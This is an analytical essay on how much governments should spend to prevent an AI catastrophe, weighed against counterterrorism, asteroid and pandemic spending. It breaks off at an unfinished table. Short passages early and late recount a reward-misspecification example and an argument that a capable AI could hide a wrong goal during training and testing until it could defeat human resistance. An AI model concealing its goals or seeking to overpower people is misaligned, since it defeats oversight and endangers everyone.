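# How much preventing an AI catastrophe is worth, compared with terrorism and other catastrophic risks

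## The question and the tools for answering it

Economists and policy analysts use cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic risk to work out how much a society should pay to make a disaster less likely. Governments make this judgment when they screen airline passengers, stockpile vaccines and watch the sky for asteroids, even though in most years the disaster would not have happened anyway. The United States has spent heavily on counterterrorism since the attacks of September 11, 2001, although terrorists kill few Americans in a typical year. Over the past decade, a growing number of economists and philosophers have asked how much it is worth paying to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems kill a large part of humanity, or all of it.

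### The catastrophes at issue

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a disaster does not qualify if humanity recovers from it, even after many millennia. They work mainly with global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. The choice of category can change the estimated risk a great deal. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, which is fifty times as high.

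Neither category contains the other. A pandemic that killed 6 billion people and left the rest alive would be a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe, but a calculation that counts only deaths would miss it. Usage also varies. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), for example, applies "global catastrophic risk" to anything that could cause death on a global scale, with no fixed threshold.

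AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or through loss of control. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm more effectively. The economics newsletter Platypus Economics gives the examples of shutting down a power grid, crippling a hospital and designing a pathogen. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Developers train AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores their outputs, and it is hard to write a rule that captures what people want. Shulman and Thornley describe a model trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When the researchers moved the coin, the model still went as far right as it could. Shulman and Thornley argue that a far more capable system with a wrong goal would have reason to perform well in training and hide that goal until AI systems were collectively strong enough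 to defeat any human response. They also expect competition between companies and between countries to lead developers to take fewer precautions.

### How the idea developed

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, was one of the first to argue that cost-benefit analysis can handle extinction risks even when the probabilities and consequences are known only within wide bounds. He did so in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). In 2007, Jason Matheny made a more formal estimate and concluded that halving this century's risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact would be worth much more than it cost. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, researchers at first studied mostly natural hazards, turned to climate change around 2010 and have moved to AI in the last decade. They published about 10 studies on such risks in 2010 and about 150 in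 2023.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Governments already have budgets for those other risks, but the statement didn't include a figure for how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Economists, including Charles Jones of Stanford, have since tried to estimate one.

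### The argument and its two readings

The case for large spending runs roughly as follows.

1. Governments accept large costs to reduce small probabilities of mass death.
2. Advanced AI poses a risk at least as large as those risks, if size means probability multiplied by harm.
3. Money can reduce the risk from AI.
4. So comparable or larger spending on that risk is justified.

As written, this argument has a gap, because Premise 1 is a fact about what governments do and the conclusion is about what they would be justified in doing. There are two ways to fill the gap, and they require different evidence.

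The consistency argument adds the principle that similar risks should be treated similarly. A government that pays heavily to avert terrorist attacks has no good reason to pay little to avert something at least as bad and at least as likely. This argument is easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to put a price on a life. But a government can also become consistent by cutting its counterterrorism budget, and that may be the right response if John Mueller and Mark Stewart are correct that the growth in US homeland security spending after 2001 far exceeded what its benefits could justify. The principle also needs a fuller account of what makes risks similar than premise 2 gives. If two risks are equally large but spending would halve one and barely reduce the other, it would be odd to spend the same on both.

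The cost-benefit argument drops the precedent and funds any measure whose benefits exceed its costs. Other budgets then matter only as evidence that governments already accept this kind of reasoning. Shulman and Thornley argue this way. They hold that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all, because the deaths of people now alive are reason enough. They avoid resting policy on the value of future generations because, in their view, that would commit governments to extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. The cost-benefit argument requires quantifying premise 3, since someone has to estimate how far spending would reduce the risk, not just show that it can.

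The consistency and cost-benefit arguments can support very different levels of spending. Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year on some threat and this saves 50 lives a year, at $200 million per life. On the consistency argument, it should be willing to pay the same amount to save a life from AI. On the cost-benefit argument, it should pay no more than the value US regulators usually put on preventing a death, which is somewhat more than $10 million.

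### Expected value

Both arguments multiply probability by harm. The product is the expected loss, which is the average loss over many repetitions of the same gamble. If an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 100 deaths a year. If an event that would kill 8 billion people has a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 80,000 deaths a year. So premise 2 can be true even if an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a major terrorist attack.

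With expected values, the test for a measure fits on one line:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the disaster without the measure, r is the share of that probability the measure removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of the measure. For AI, p, r and L are all disputed, and there may be no well-founded way to estimate p, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty or deep uncertainty. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, concedes in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), that this makes the expected-value framework harder to apply. He would still use cost-benefit analysis because he sees no other disciplined way to weigh a loss of this size.

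### The value of a statistical life

Comparing L with C requires expressing both in money. Economists start from willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, not the amount anyone would pay to escape certain death. Applying it to a large risk, or to the death of everyone at once, requires a further argument. It also covers only people who can pay, so it leaves out future people, who, as Leigh observes, cannot vote, bargain or buy insurance.

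Researchers estimate VSL in two main ways. In wage studies, they compare pay in jobs that are alike except for their danger. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for an extra $1,000 a year, the implied VSL is again $10 million. In surveys, they ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. Wages reflect real choices, though workers may misjudge the danger and risky jobs tend to differ in other ways. Surveys can cover risks that wages don't reflect, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

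The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department adjusts the figure for prices and real incomes. It has continued that practice into 2026, but two other agencies have changed theirs.

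The smaller change concerns children. In a February 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026), the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance from 2024 that had set the VSL for minors at $26 million, twice the adult figure, and went back to one VSL for all ages. One reason was that the evidence for doubling was thin. It came from four survey studies, whose subjects included parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida.

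The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in January 2026. In its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (EPA 2026). It had previously used about $11.7 million per statistical life, according to a New York Times figure repeated in Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*. The agency said it made the change because point estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It will still count emissions, and may return to dollar values once it trusts the modelling.

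EPA did not formally set the VSL to zero. But benefits are easy to treat as zero when an analysis gives costs in dollars and benefits only in tons, and critics read the change that way. In an email quoted by Carrier Management (2026), W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt professor who helped develop the federal method, called it unprecedented to put a zero value on expected lives saved. An EPA spokesperson responded to such criticism by saying that the agency was not ignoring or undervaluing the health effects.

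The dispute matters for AI because it concerns how much evidence an agency needs before it puts a dollar value on a benefit. Epidemiologists have studied air pollution and mortality for decades, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. An agency that considers the benefits of cleaner air too uncertain to value in dollars could hardly put a dollar value on a lower risk of extinction.

### Discounting

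Costs usually come before benefits, and analysts use a discount rate to compare the two. A benefit of $1 billion fifty years from now is worth about $372 million today at 2% a year, $228 million at 3%, and $34 million at 7%. US agencies take their rates from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for regulatory analysis. The 2003 version prescribed 3% and 7%. The 2023 revision replaced them with a single 2% rate. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* defends that change as fairer to future generations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the budget office rescinded the revision early in 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. EPA's turbine analysis follows the 2003 text in using 3% and 7%.

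The choice of discount rate matters less if the danger from AI is close. Over ten years, a 7% rate roughly halves the value of a benefit, and a 2% rate reduces it by about a fifth. The rate becomes decisive when the calculation includes people who will live centuries from now. In an example from Leigh's lecture, a 5% annual rate would make Christopher Columbus's life count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

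Leigh also gives the standard formula for social welfare with a term for survival added:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

The integral runs from now into the indefinite future. E is the expected value, ρ is the discount rate, and u(c_t) is the wellbeing that people get from consumption at time t. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In a depression or a war, c_t falls and later recovers. Extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so nothing after it adds to W. Leigh therefore treats extinction as different in structure from other disasters, not just larger.

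### Average, marginal and break-even

Airbags illustrate the remaining tools. Americans spend an estimated $6 billion a year on them, Platypus Economics reports, and they save about 5,000 lives a year, which works out at $1.2 million per life. With a VSL of $10 million, the benefit is about $50 billion a year.

The $1.2 million is an average, but a decision about more spending should depend on the marginal figure, which is the cost per life saved by the additional spending. Suppose regulators required another $1 billion a year of airbags and these saved 50 more lives. The average over the whole programme would still be only $1.4 million per life, but the extra airbags would cost $20 million per life and fail the test. Similarly, even if AI safety work as a whole has been worth its cost, a tenfold increase might not be.

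Break-even analysis starts with the cost of a measure and calculates how large the benefit must be to justify it. Airbags that cost $6 billion a year break even if they save 600 lives a year, so an analyst who distrusts the estimate of 5,000 can still approve them. The method is most useful when the probability is unknown. For example, a security programme might cost $1 billion a year and halve the chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. It breaks even if the attack would otherwise have a 20% chance of happening each year, and officials can then ask whether 20% is believable.

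For AI the threshold is extremely low. There are about 340 million Americans, and at $14.2 million each, their deaths would be a loss of about $4.8 quadrillion, assuming that VSL can be applied to a loss that large. A $10 billion programme would then repay its cost if it lowered the probability of their deaths by about 2 in a million. But no one can measure whether a programme has lowered the probability by that much or not at all.

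## Counterterrorism spending as a precedent for AI

Counterterrorism is the obvious precedent for the consistency argument because the United States has spent heavily on it, even though terrorism poses a tiny yearly risk to any one American. This precedent supports the case for AI spending only if the counterterrorism money was well spent.

### Spending and deaths since 2001

There is no exact total for US counterterrorism spending, but *Counterterrorism Spending*, a 2018 Stimson Center report, puts it at $2.8 trillion for fiscal years 2002 to 2017. That includes $979 billion for homeland security and $1.7 trillion for the Defense Department's war and emergency funds. Homeland security spending rose from about $16 billion in 2001 to $74 billion in 2009, and was still about $71 billion in 2017. The report relied on the White House budget office's tally of homeland security spending across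 the government, in which each agency decided which of its programs counted. The tally ran until fiscal year 2017, when Congress turned it into a report on cybersecurity. According to the Stimson report, the $2.8 trillion could be too low because it leaves out most classified spending, or too high because it includes everything labeled as war funding, and Congress had begun to put ordinary defense costs under that label to escape budget caps.

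Brown University's Costs of War Project gives a much larger figure, $8 trillion for the post-9/11 wars through 2021, which it restated this September in *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026). The breakdown in the project's *U.S. Federal Budget* explains most of the gap. The $8 trillion includes $2.2 trillion for veterans' care, much of it still to come, more than $1 trillion in interest, and about $900 billion of growth in the Pentagon's ordinary budget. It also includes $1.1 trillion for homeland security, but this figure needs some caution because the project describes it in one place as spending to prevent and counter terrorism, and in another as everything the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has spent, which would include immigration enforcement.

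The roughly $1 trillion spent on homeland security is the better figure to compare with AI, because airport screening and domestic intelligence are mainly meant to stop attacks on Americans, while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had several aims.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has long criticised counterterrorism spending, found that terrorists murdered 3,577 people on US soil from 1975 to 2025. An American's chance of dying in an attack was therefore about 1 in 4 million a year, and the chance of dying in an ordinary homicide was 284 times as high. The September 11 attacks and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing account for 88% of the deaths. Without them, the toll is about 8 people a year, a chance of roughly 1 in 33 million. The average is a poor guide to almost any single year, because the chance was about 1 in 100,000 in 2001 and far below 1 in 4 million in most other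 years.

*Muslim-American Involvement with Violent Extremism, 2001-2025* (Kurzman 2026) attributes 159 deaths since September 11 to Muslim-American extremists, compared with about 399,000 murders of all kinds over the same period. The Cato Institute estimates that the current chance of dying in an attack by a foreign-born terrorist is about 1 in 85 million per year.

### The break-even calculation

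These odds are for a country that was already spending heavily on counterterrorism, so they can't show by themselves that the money was wasted. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, avoided this problem by asking how many attacks the spending would have to stop to repay its cost. Mueller is a political scientist at Ohio State University, and Stewart directs a centre for infrastructure reliability at the University of Newcastle in Australia.

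Mueller and Stewart again calculate the benefit as p × r × L, but p is now the number of successful attacks a year without the measures. They explain r, the share of the risk removed, using the example of a dangerous bend in a road. A warning sign reduces the risk by making accidents rarer, and a crash barrier reduces it by making them less harmful.

They looked only at the increase in spending after 2001, and used these inputs:

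- The added cost is $75 billion a year in 2010 dollars. Federal homeland security accounts for $50 billion of it, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion.
- The loss is $100 million per attack. They had in mind something like the car bomb that a man failed to detonate in Times Square in 2010.
- The added spending removes 45% of the original risk. Older security measures and a more watchful public remove another 50%, so the total reduction is 95%.

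Setting the benefit equal to the cost and solving for p gives

p = $75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

The inputs reproduce the published figure of 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. The usual description of this figure, which Mueller and Stewart give, is that the added spending would have to prevent or protect against that many attacks. This is wrong, because p is the number of attacks that would succeed without the measures, and the added spending stops only 45% of them, or 750. At $100 million each, those 750 attacks account for the $75 billion. The number of attacks the spending must avert is C / L, whatever the value of r. The assumption about r only affects how many attacks terrorists would have to be attempting.

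Mueller and Stewart (2014) state this more carefully in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* and change two inputs. They now assume that the added spending removes 50% of the risk and that a Times Square bomb would cause $500 million in losses. The second change followed the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people but disrupted the city for nearly four days while police hunted the bombers. The table uses their revised inputs, and the last column is calculated by division.

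| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks without any measures | Attacks the added spending must avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 750 a year |
| Boston or Times Square bombing | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| London bombings | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 3 every 8 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 13 years |
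| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 67 years |

The headline number therefore fell from 1,667 to 150 in three years, partly because of a better estimate of the loss and partly because the later figure counts only the attacks averted. I think 150 is the fairer number, and it doesn't change the conclusion, because it is still one Boston bombing every two or three days.

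Counting lives gives a similar result. The U.S. government spent $72 billion on domestic counterterrorism in 2016. In the Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017), Mueller divides that amount by $15 million per life, a value from a study for the Department of Homeland Security that accounts for people's particular dread of terrorism. The spending would have to prevent 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. Islamist terrorists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since September 11.

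Some counterterrorism programmes may still be worth the money. The FBI spends about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. Mueller and Stewart calculate that, if this spending removes 90% of the risk, it breaks even when the country would otherwise suffer one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years. They also think that hardened cockpit doors are probably worth the money and that air marshals are not. Cheap measures tend to come first and reduce risk the most. They cite a study of shopping centres in which asking people to report suspicious packages cut the risk by 60%, while far more expensive bag searches at the entrances cut it by 15%.

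### How officials neglected probability

Mueller and Stewart blame the overspending on what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, people stop thinking about how unlikely it is. Mueller and Stewart argue that officials catered to this tendency instead of correcting it.

Their clearest example is a scoring system that DHS often used to decide which targets to protect. A target could get up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. DHS then added the two scores. Suppose one target scores 80 for vulnerability and consequences and 0 for likelihood, and another scores 50 and 20. The first ranks higher, with 80 points to 70, even though nobody is going to attack it. Multiplying the scores would give 0 for the first and 1,000 for the second.

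DHS also ranked risks without estimating their size. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, but it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami, and neither comparison is enough to work out how much to spend on defences. Mueller and Stewart add that officials exaggerated the terrorists' abilities and the importance of the targets, with nearly half of federal homeland security spending going to "critical infrastructure" and "key resources". In 2008 the secretary of homeland security called the struggle against terrorism existential, but no terrorist attack so far has come close to being existential in Ord's sense.

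Some of the criticism has official support. A National Research Council committee, which Congress had asked to examine DHS, reported in 2010 that the department had good methods for analyzing the risk of natural disasters, but the committee found no adequate risk analysis for terrorism. When congressional auditors asked for a cost-benefit study of scanning every US-bound shipping container, DHS replied that doing the study would be too burdensome.

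Mueller and Stewart suggest that DHS could have learned from insurers. In 2009 the median annual premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies that insurers put the annual chance of losing the building at less than 1 in 30,000. I would give this less weight than they do. The federal government had agreed to reinsure part of the losses from a major attack, so the premium did not need to cover the worst cases, which are what the dispute is about.

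### What defenders of the spending can say

The first thing to say in its defence is that few Americans die in attacks because the spending works. The Stimson Center group, which included Mueller, took no position on whether the low death toll shows waste or success. Mueller and Stewart offer several reasons for doubting that deterrence accounts for much of it:

- In the twelve years after September 11, 54 cases came to light of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States. They killed 19 people, and many of the plots were small, such as setting off a grenade in a mall trash bin.
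- Agencies usually publicise the plots they foil. Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* asked officials for examples of secret successes, even in general terms, and got none.
- Prosecutors convicted some suspected terrorists of minor offences and gave them short sentences. None of them appears in a later plot.
- There were few plots in the months after September 11, before most of the new measures were in place.
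- A determined terrorist who finds one target well guarded can easily choose another.

This isn't conclusive, since someone who abandoned the idea of an attack before telling anyone would leave no trace. But Mueller and Stewart calculate that counterterrorism measures would have to be preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year for the yearly risk from terrorism without them to reach 1 in 100,000, the level at which regulators start to call a hazard unacceptable. If all the plots exposed in the decade after September 11 had succeeded, they would together have killed far fewer people than that.

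A second defence is that fear is a real cost, which is true, but the calculation already allows for it to some extent. Of the roughly $200 billion that September 11 cost, the lives lost account for only $20 billion and physical damage for $30 billion. Most of the rest is lost economic output, much of it because people stopped flying and travelling. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) accept that terrorism causes extraordinary fear, but hold that officials should not let emotion overwhelm analysis. The editor of the journal that published their other 2014 paper similarly argues on his blog, Conversable Economist, that it is defensible to spend more to prevent a death from terrorism than a death from cancer, but not to spend without limit.

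The cost of overreaction is a harder problem for Mueller and Stewart, because their $200 billion estimate of the losses from September 11 leaves out the wars that followed. Those wars cost about $7 trillion, which is the Brown total minus homeland security. If another such attack would set off equally expensive wars, the added $75 billion a year in security spending would break even by averting one attack about every 95 years, instead of three every eight years. Mueller and Stewart reply that security spending did not replace war after 2001, since the United States chose both. They would rather restrain the overreaction directly, which costs much less. That seems like good advice, but a homeland security official can't control whether the next president starts a war.

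The third defence of counterterrorism spending, and the most important for AI, is that a nuclear or biological attack accounts for most of the expected loss from terrorism. If a nuclear bomb in Manhattan would cost $5 trillion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, as much as ten Boston bombings. Mueller and Stewart's tables don't include a biological attack, but the arithmetic would be the same. Mueller and Stewart answer that anyone worried about nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it. Most homeland security spending goes on much smaller threats, and guarding office buildings does nothing to stop a nuclear bomb.

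### The one percent doctrine

In late 2001, US officials worried that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney thought that if there was a 1% chance of this, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

A 1% chance of a $5 trillion loss is an expected loss of $50 billion. A rule that treats the 1% chance as a certainty raises that to $5 trillion, a hundred times as much. The rule also gives a 1% threat the same priority as a 60% threat, so it is useless for deciding between them when money is short.

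In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein objects to the doctrine because precautions such as preventive war carry risks of their own, sometimes including worst cases, and a rule that looks at only one side of the decision will miss them. He still thinks governments shouldn't ignore unlikely disasters. The security analyst Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, makes the same point about nuclear power. Worst-case thinking can equally support rejecting a new plant, because it could melt down, or building it, because without it the country might run short of electricity and fall into chaos.

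The same problem would come up with AI. Under the doctrine, someone who claims a 1% chance that AI systems will escape human control could demand a halt to development. Someone else who claims a 1% chance that China will build dangerous systems first could demand that the United States speed up.

Supporters of AI safety spending don't need the one percent doctrine, which treats a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty. Critics are wrong to attribute it to supporters who multiply probability by harm, because that calculation gives a 1% chance only 1% of the weight of a certainty. The criticism is fair only when someone concludes from "AI could kill everyone" that nothing else matters, without giving a probability or counting the cost of the precaution.

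### What follows for an AI budget

If Mueller and Stewart are right, a government can make its spending on terrorism and AI consistent by cutting its counterterrorism budget, and it need not spend the savings on AI. They cite estimates, from experts Bjørn Lomborg assembled, that $2 billion spent on immunisation and nutrition in poor countries could save more than 1.5 million lives.

Using counterterrorism spending as a precedent for AI would also mean accepting its cost per death prevented. If the $72 billion spent in 2016 prevented 500 deaths, which is a generous guess, preventing each one cost $144 million, almost ten times the value the DHS study used for preventing a death.

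If the defenders are right that the spending is justified, its relevance to AI depends on why it is justified. One possible reason is that terrorist attacks cause panic and economic disruption far beyond their death toll, but this may not apply to AI at all. Another is deterrence, which depends on facts about how terrorists behave. The argument about nuclear and biological attacks does apply to AI, because it rests on a small probability of an enormous loss. However, someone who accepts that reasoning can apply it to AI directly, without the precedent.

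Either way, the precedent on its own doesn't tell us how much to spend on AI.

### The AI Belief-Consistency Letter

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter by Lee posted to an online forum about AI risk, uses military spending as the precedent instead. It compares $800 billion a year for the US military with $0.1 billion for AI safety, and Lee infers that policymakers must believe AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk. If the military risk to a country like the United States is no worse than an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, the spending ratio implies a chance of at most 0.001% for such a catastrophe from AI. Lee contrasts this with surveys in which the median AI expert estimates 5% to 12% and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predictions, estimates 2.1%.

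The ratio is unreliable because it compares one country's military budget, $800 billion, with Lee's low estimate of AI safety funding in the whole world, $0.1 billion. The US AI Safety Institute, the government body that Lee mentions, had about $10 million, which would make the ratio 80,000 to 1. US military spending has also grown since then, and the Costs of War Project puts national defense spending for fiscal 2026 above $1 trillion.

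The more serious problem is that the size of a budget doesn't reveal the size of the risk. One commenter calls the first step of the letter a non sequitur, and another points out that what matters is the change that extra spending makes. It's possible to say exactly when Lee's inference would work. Let x be the budget for a threat and L the expected loss that remains after the spending. Let e be the percentage by which L falls when the budget rises by 1%. Then one more dollar reduces the expected loss by

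e × L / x

A government that allocates its money well will move it between threats until this quantity is the same for all of them. If a government has done this, budgets in a ratio of 8,000 to 1 imply losses in the same ratio, but only if e is the same for both threats.

In a footnote, Lee assumes that a 10% increase in spending would reduce AI risk and military risk by the same percentage, and calls this very reasonable. It seems much less reasonable in dollars, since an extra 10% is $80 billion for the military but $10 million for AI safety. The assumption could be true of a badly neglected field, but the letter gives no evidence for it.

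Lee replies that uncertainty helps the case. If there is a 50% chance that AI spending works as well as military spending, in percentage terms, then its expected effect is at least half as large, and a factor of two hardly matters when the spending differs by a factor of 8,000. The arithmetic is correct, but anyone who thinks that $10 million has almost no chance of doing what $80 billion does will reject the 50%.

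A weaker version of the argument still holds, and I think it is more useful. Lee supposes, for illustration, that spending 10% more on the military reduces military risk by 10%. An extra $1 billion would then reduce it by about 0.125%. If the chance of a military catastrophe is 8% and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2.1%, that $1 billion would do more good in AI safety if it reduced AI risk by more than about 0.5%. These inputs are guesses, but this version depends on how much risk the next billion dollars would remove, which people can at least try to estimate.

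Even this ignores the purposes a military budget serves besides preventing a catastrophe at home, such as protecting allies and projecting power abroad. The Costs of War Project estimates that the United States has spent at least $3.4 trillion since 2012 on countering China militarily, an average of $260 billion a year. A commenter on the letter adds that military spending rewards constituents and makes politicians look good. Lee accepts that the letter probably won't persuade politicians with such motives. But if those motives explain part of the budget, the budget doesn't show what politicians believe about the risk.

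Another commenter asks what the money would buy, since armies know how to turn money into defence but it isn't clear that anyone knows how to turn it into safe AI. Lee replies that an army whose enemies had built drone swarms that defeat every known defence would look for new defences rather than cut its budget a hundredfold. When the commenter objects that only concrete plans translate into a budget, Lee suggests better security at AI companies, research grants, and a reserve fund to compensate workers and businesses if governments ever have to shut AI systems down. The drone example is a good argument for funding research when no solution is in sight, but it doesn't show that the research budget should be anywhere near the size of the military one.

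One argument in the letter doesn't depend on budgets. Someone who puts the risk at 0.001% might change their mind after studying the question further. If there is more than a 0.05% chance that they would come to agree with the experts on a figure of at least 2%, their present estimate is too low, because 0.05% of 2% is already 0.001%. So a very low estimate requires great confidence that the experts are wrong.

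### A risk with a record and a risk without one

Mueller and Stewart's analysis relies on terrorism's long record, which shows how often attacks happen and roughly what they cost. They also use the record to argue that anyone who expects much worse attacks should explain why terrorists would suddenly become so much more capable. They have some grounds for this. In 1996 the historian Walter Laqueur wrote that some terrorist groups would almost certainly use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future, and fifteen years later Mueller and Stewart did not think this had happened.

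There can be no record of how often AI causes human extinction, because it could happen only once. The absence of past cases is weak evidence of safety, since the danger is supposed to come from systems more capable than any before them. Without a record, the probability has to be estimated from theory, trends and expert judgment, which are easier to get wrong than a count of terrorist attacks. Mistakes about AI are also harder to correct. A government that spends too little on airport security will probably learn of its mistake from an attack the country survives, and can then spend more.

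Terrorists also respond to what governments do. If the police guard one building, terrorists can attack another, so guarding the first helps less than it seems to. Something similar applies to AI misuse, where people choose the targets. It is less clear whether this applies to loss of control. Looking for a fault in how developers train a system doesn't move the fault elsewhere, but a capable system with the wrong goal might hide that goal from the people testing it, as Shulman and Thornley fear.

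By one of Mueller's own tests, the risk from terrorism is acceptable but the risk from AI is not. In the Cato Institute chapter, he says that regulators tend to accept a hazard if it kills fewer than 1 in 1 million people a year, or perhaps 1 in 2 million. Terrorism is below both limits, at 1 in 4 million. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.1%. Spread evenly over about 78 years, that gives each person a yearly risk of death of roughly 1 in 37,000, which is far above the limits and also above the 1 in 100,000 at which a risk starts to count as unacceptable. The chance of the catastrophe would have to be below about 0.08% for the yearly risk to fall under 1 in 1 million. It is therefore consistent to think that the United States spends too much on counterterrorism and too little on preventing an AI catastrophe.

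The precedent still supports a more modest point, that governments already accept that a low probability is no reason to spend nothing. They track asteroids and prepare for pandemics as well as fight terrorism. Mueller and Stewart accept this principle too. Their case for the FBI's $3 billion a year depends on an attack that might come once in 60 years, and they allow that some people will find that plausible enough to justify the money.

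## Spending on asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and why it differs

The United States multiplied its homeland security budget after the September 11 attacks. Asteroids, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI could each kill far more people than terrorists ever have, but none has recently caused a comparable disaster. Spending on them is therefore a better test of how governments treat disasters they know about only from forecasts or from events long ago.

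### What governments spend on AI safety

Of the three main government bodies in Europe and the United States that examine advanced AI, the UK's AI Security Institute has the most money. It tests the most powerful models before companies release them. The UK's science and technology department planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In its October 2026 Budget, the government added £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If ministers spread the addition evenly over the last three years of the plan, the institute will have £100 million in each of those years. The Budget also put £40 million into a unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents and £140 million into backing British AI companies (Professional Security, *Budget comments*).

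The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget and adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027. Of the extra money, $11 million would go to evaluating American and foreign models for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security, and $5 million to publishing evaluations and promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values", according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte,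 who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The figure for the European Union is the least reliable of the three. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives €46.5 million for the office and compares it with the UK institute's initial £100 million, so the sum is probably start-up money rather than a yearly budget. The office also does much besides safety, and only a little over 40 of its more than 140 staff work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

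If the European figure is a single year's spending, the three bodies together spend about $150 million a year before the British increase. That total leaves out research grants, such as the $20 million for AI safety that Shulman and Thornley attribute to the US National Science Foundation in 2023, but it includes work on problems that are far from catastrophic. It is therefore reasonable only as an order of magnitude.

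Separately from government spending, OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to the UK institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised £200 million in credits for their own models to a planned British lab for detecting biological threats, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. The nearest figure for philanthropy is an estimate, cited in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, but this does not separate donors from governments and companies.

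### Four risks side by side

The best source on asteroids is Chevalier's *Existential AI risk* (2025), a short discussion of Charles Jones's work on how much to spend on AI safety. Most of the other probabilities below come from forecasts that Shulman and Thornley collected, converted to yearly rates. The AI probability is Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over a century, and other estimates are far higher or lower.

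| Risk | Yearly probability | Deaths if it happens | Yearly public spending on prevention | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
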